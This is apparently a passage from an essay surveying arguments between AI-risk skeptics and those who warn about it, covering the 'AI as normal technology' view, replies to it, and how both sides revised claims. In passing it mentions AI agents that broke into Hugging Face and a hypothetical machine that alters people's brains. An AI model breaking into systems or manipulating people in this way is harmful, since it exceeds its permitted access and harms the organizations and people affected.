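The survey supports this explanation only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. Field had each participant read a short text, usually one warning about the dangers of advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This suggests that many skeptics have some other reason for their view, although one short text can teach only a little.

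The sample is also small and not very representative. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work. Experts with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

### AI as a normal technology

The strongest skeptical position today comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They don't expect AI's effects to be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Prospect magazine contrasted their view with the warnings of Daniel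 Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

Their argument depends on the difference between what a technology can do and what people do with it. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then other organizations have to change how they work. The last stage is usually the slowest, especially in fields where a mistake can kill someone. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around the motors, which took decades. A better AI model doesn't automatically speed up that kind of change.

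In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view for a time of much faster progress. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They treat that delay as a problem to work on, and ask whether researchers and regulators can speed up trials without making them less safe.

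They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and tasks that are open-ended. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this distinction. Freelance work fits it less well, because the best agent's success rate rose steeply in about a year even though people have to judge the results. AI may therefore be behind on open-ended work but improving at it fast.

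This position differs a good deal from most early skepticism. Hofstadter and Brooks reassured people by saying the machines were far off, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable machines soon and want a broad set of defenses against them. Alignment is one of these defenses, but they think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when an AI system or its user does something dangerous. Resilience matters to them because they expect highly capable models to be widely available, which makes it risky to rely on every developer to train its models well.

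The main reply is that AI could remove the human bottleneck. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, a new company staffed by AIs wouldn't have to wait for an old one to reorganize. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that such a company would still need customers, permits and the trust of regulators, and that many of these would depend on people.

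Slow adoption also delays benefits more reliably than it delays harm. A hospital has to approve an AI system before its patients gain anything from it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need the company to adopt them. AI companies, which are automating AI research, also face fewer barriers to adopting AI than hospitals do. The normal-technology view is therefore more convincing about jobs and economic growth than about accidents and attacks.

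### How have the people who warned changed?

The people who warn about AI have revised their arguments too. In 2014 Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about programming a moral theory into a powerful machine. For example, a machine told to satisfy as many human desires as possible might alter people's brains to make their desires easier to satisfy. Developers don't write moral theories into today's models, and the models can explain why altering people's brains would be wrong. People who warn about AI now worry more about whether a model will act on what it knows. This is partly a change of emphasis, since Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013.

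Sotala and Yampolskiy also described a "hardware overhang", in which computers become powerful long before anyone knows how to write an AGI program. Whoever wrote one could then run thousands or millions of copies at once. In practice, capabilities grew along with the computing power that companies bought, so there was no huge stock of idle chips when the first capable models arrived. Companies now run many copies of the same model, but they had to build the data centers first.

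Many advocates also talk less about a single AI improving itself in a basement. The AI Futures Project, for example, describes a race between companies that takes years, and it has publicly pushed back its forecasts. Advocates have mostly dropped other early ideas without retracting them, though MIRI's 2020 report on its own limited progress was an exception. Judged by the standard applied to Ng and Pinker, both sides have withdrawn some arguments and stopped repeating others.

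### Bad faith or ordinary learning?

Each side has accused the other of arguing in bad faith. Yampolskiy compares people who deny AI risk to people who deny climate change, and notes that AI researchers and executives have money and careers at stake. Timnit Gebru, a critic of the focus on extinction, is equally suspicious of people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn that AI could destroy humanity. Both conflicts of interest are real, but neither affects whether an argument is sound. The comparison with climate change is also unfair to the skeptics because, as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy acknowledge, scientists can measure and predict climate change with more confidence than anyone can predict AI.

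The claim that AI risk is too far away and the later claim that it is a distraction came mostly from different people, though it can look as if critics switched to the second when the first became harder to defend. The engineers who said in 2008 that the risk was centuries away had little in common with the civil rights researchers who called it a distraction in 2023, and the researchers' argument never depended on the engineers' forecast.

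Suspicion is more reasonable when someone keeps changing their reasons but never their conclusion. Even then, people often believe something for several reasons and mention whichever seems most relevant. It helps if they say in advance what would change their minds. Kapoor and colleagues come close to this, because they plan to repeat their open-ended research tests with better models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, we can see whether Kapoor and colleagues revise their view.
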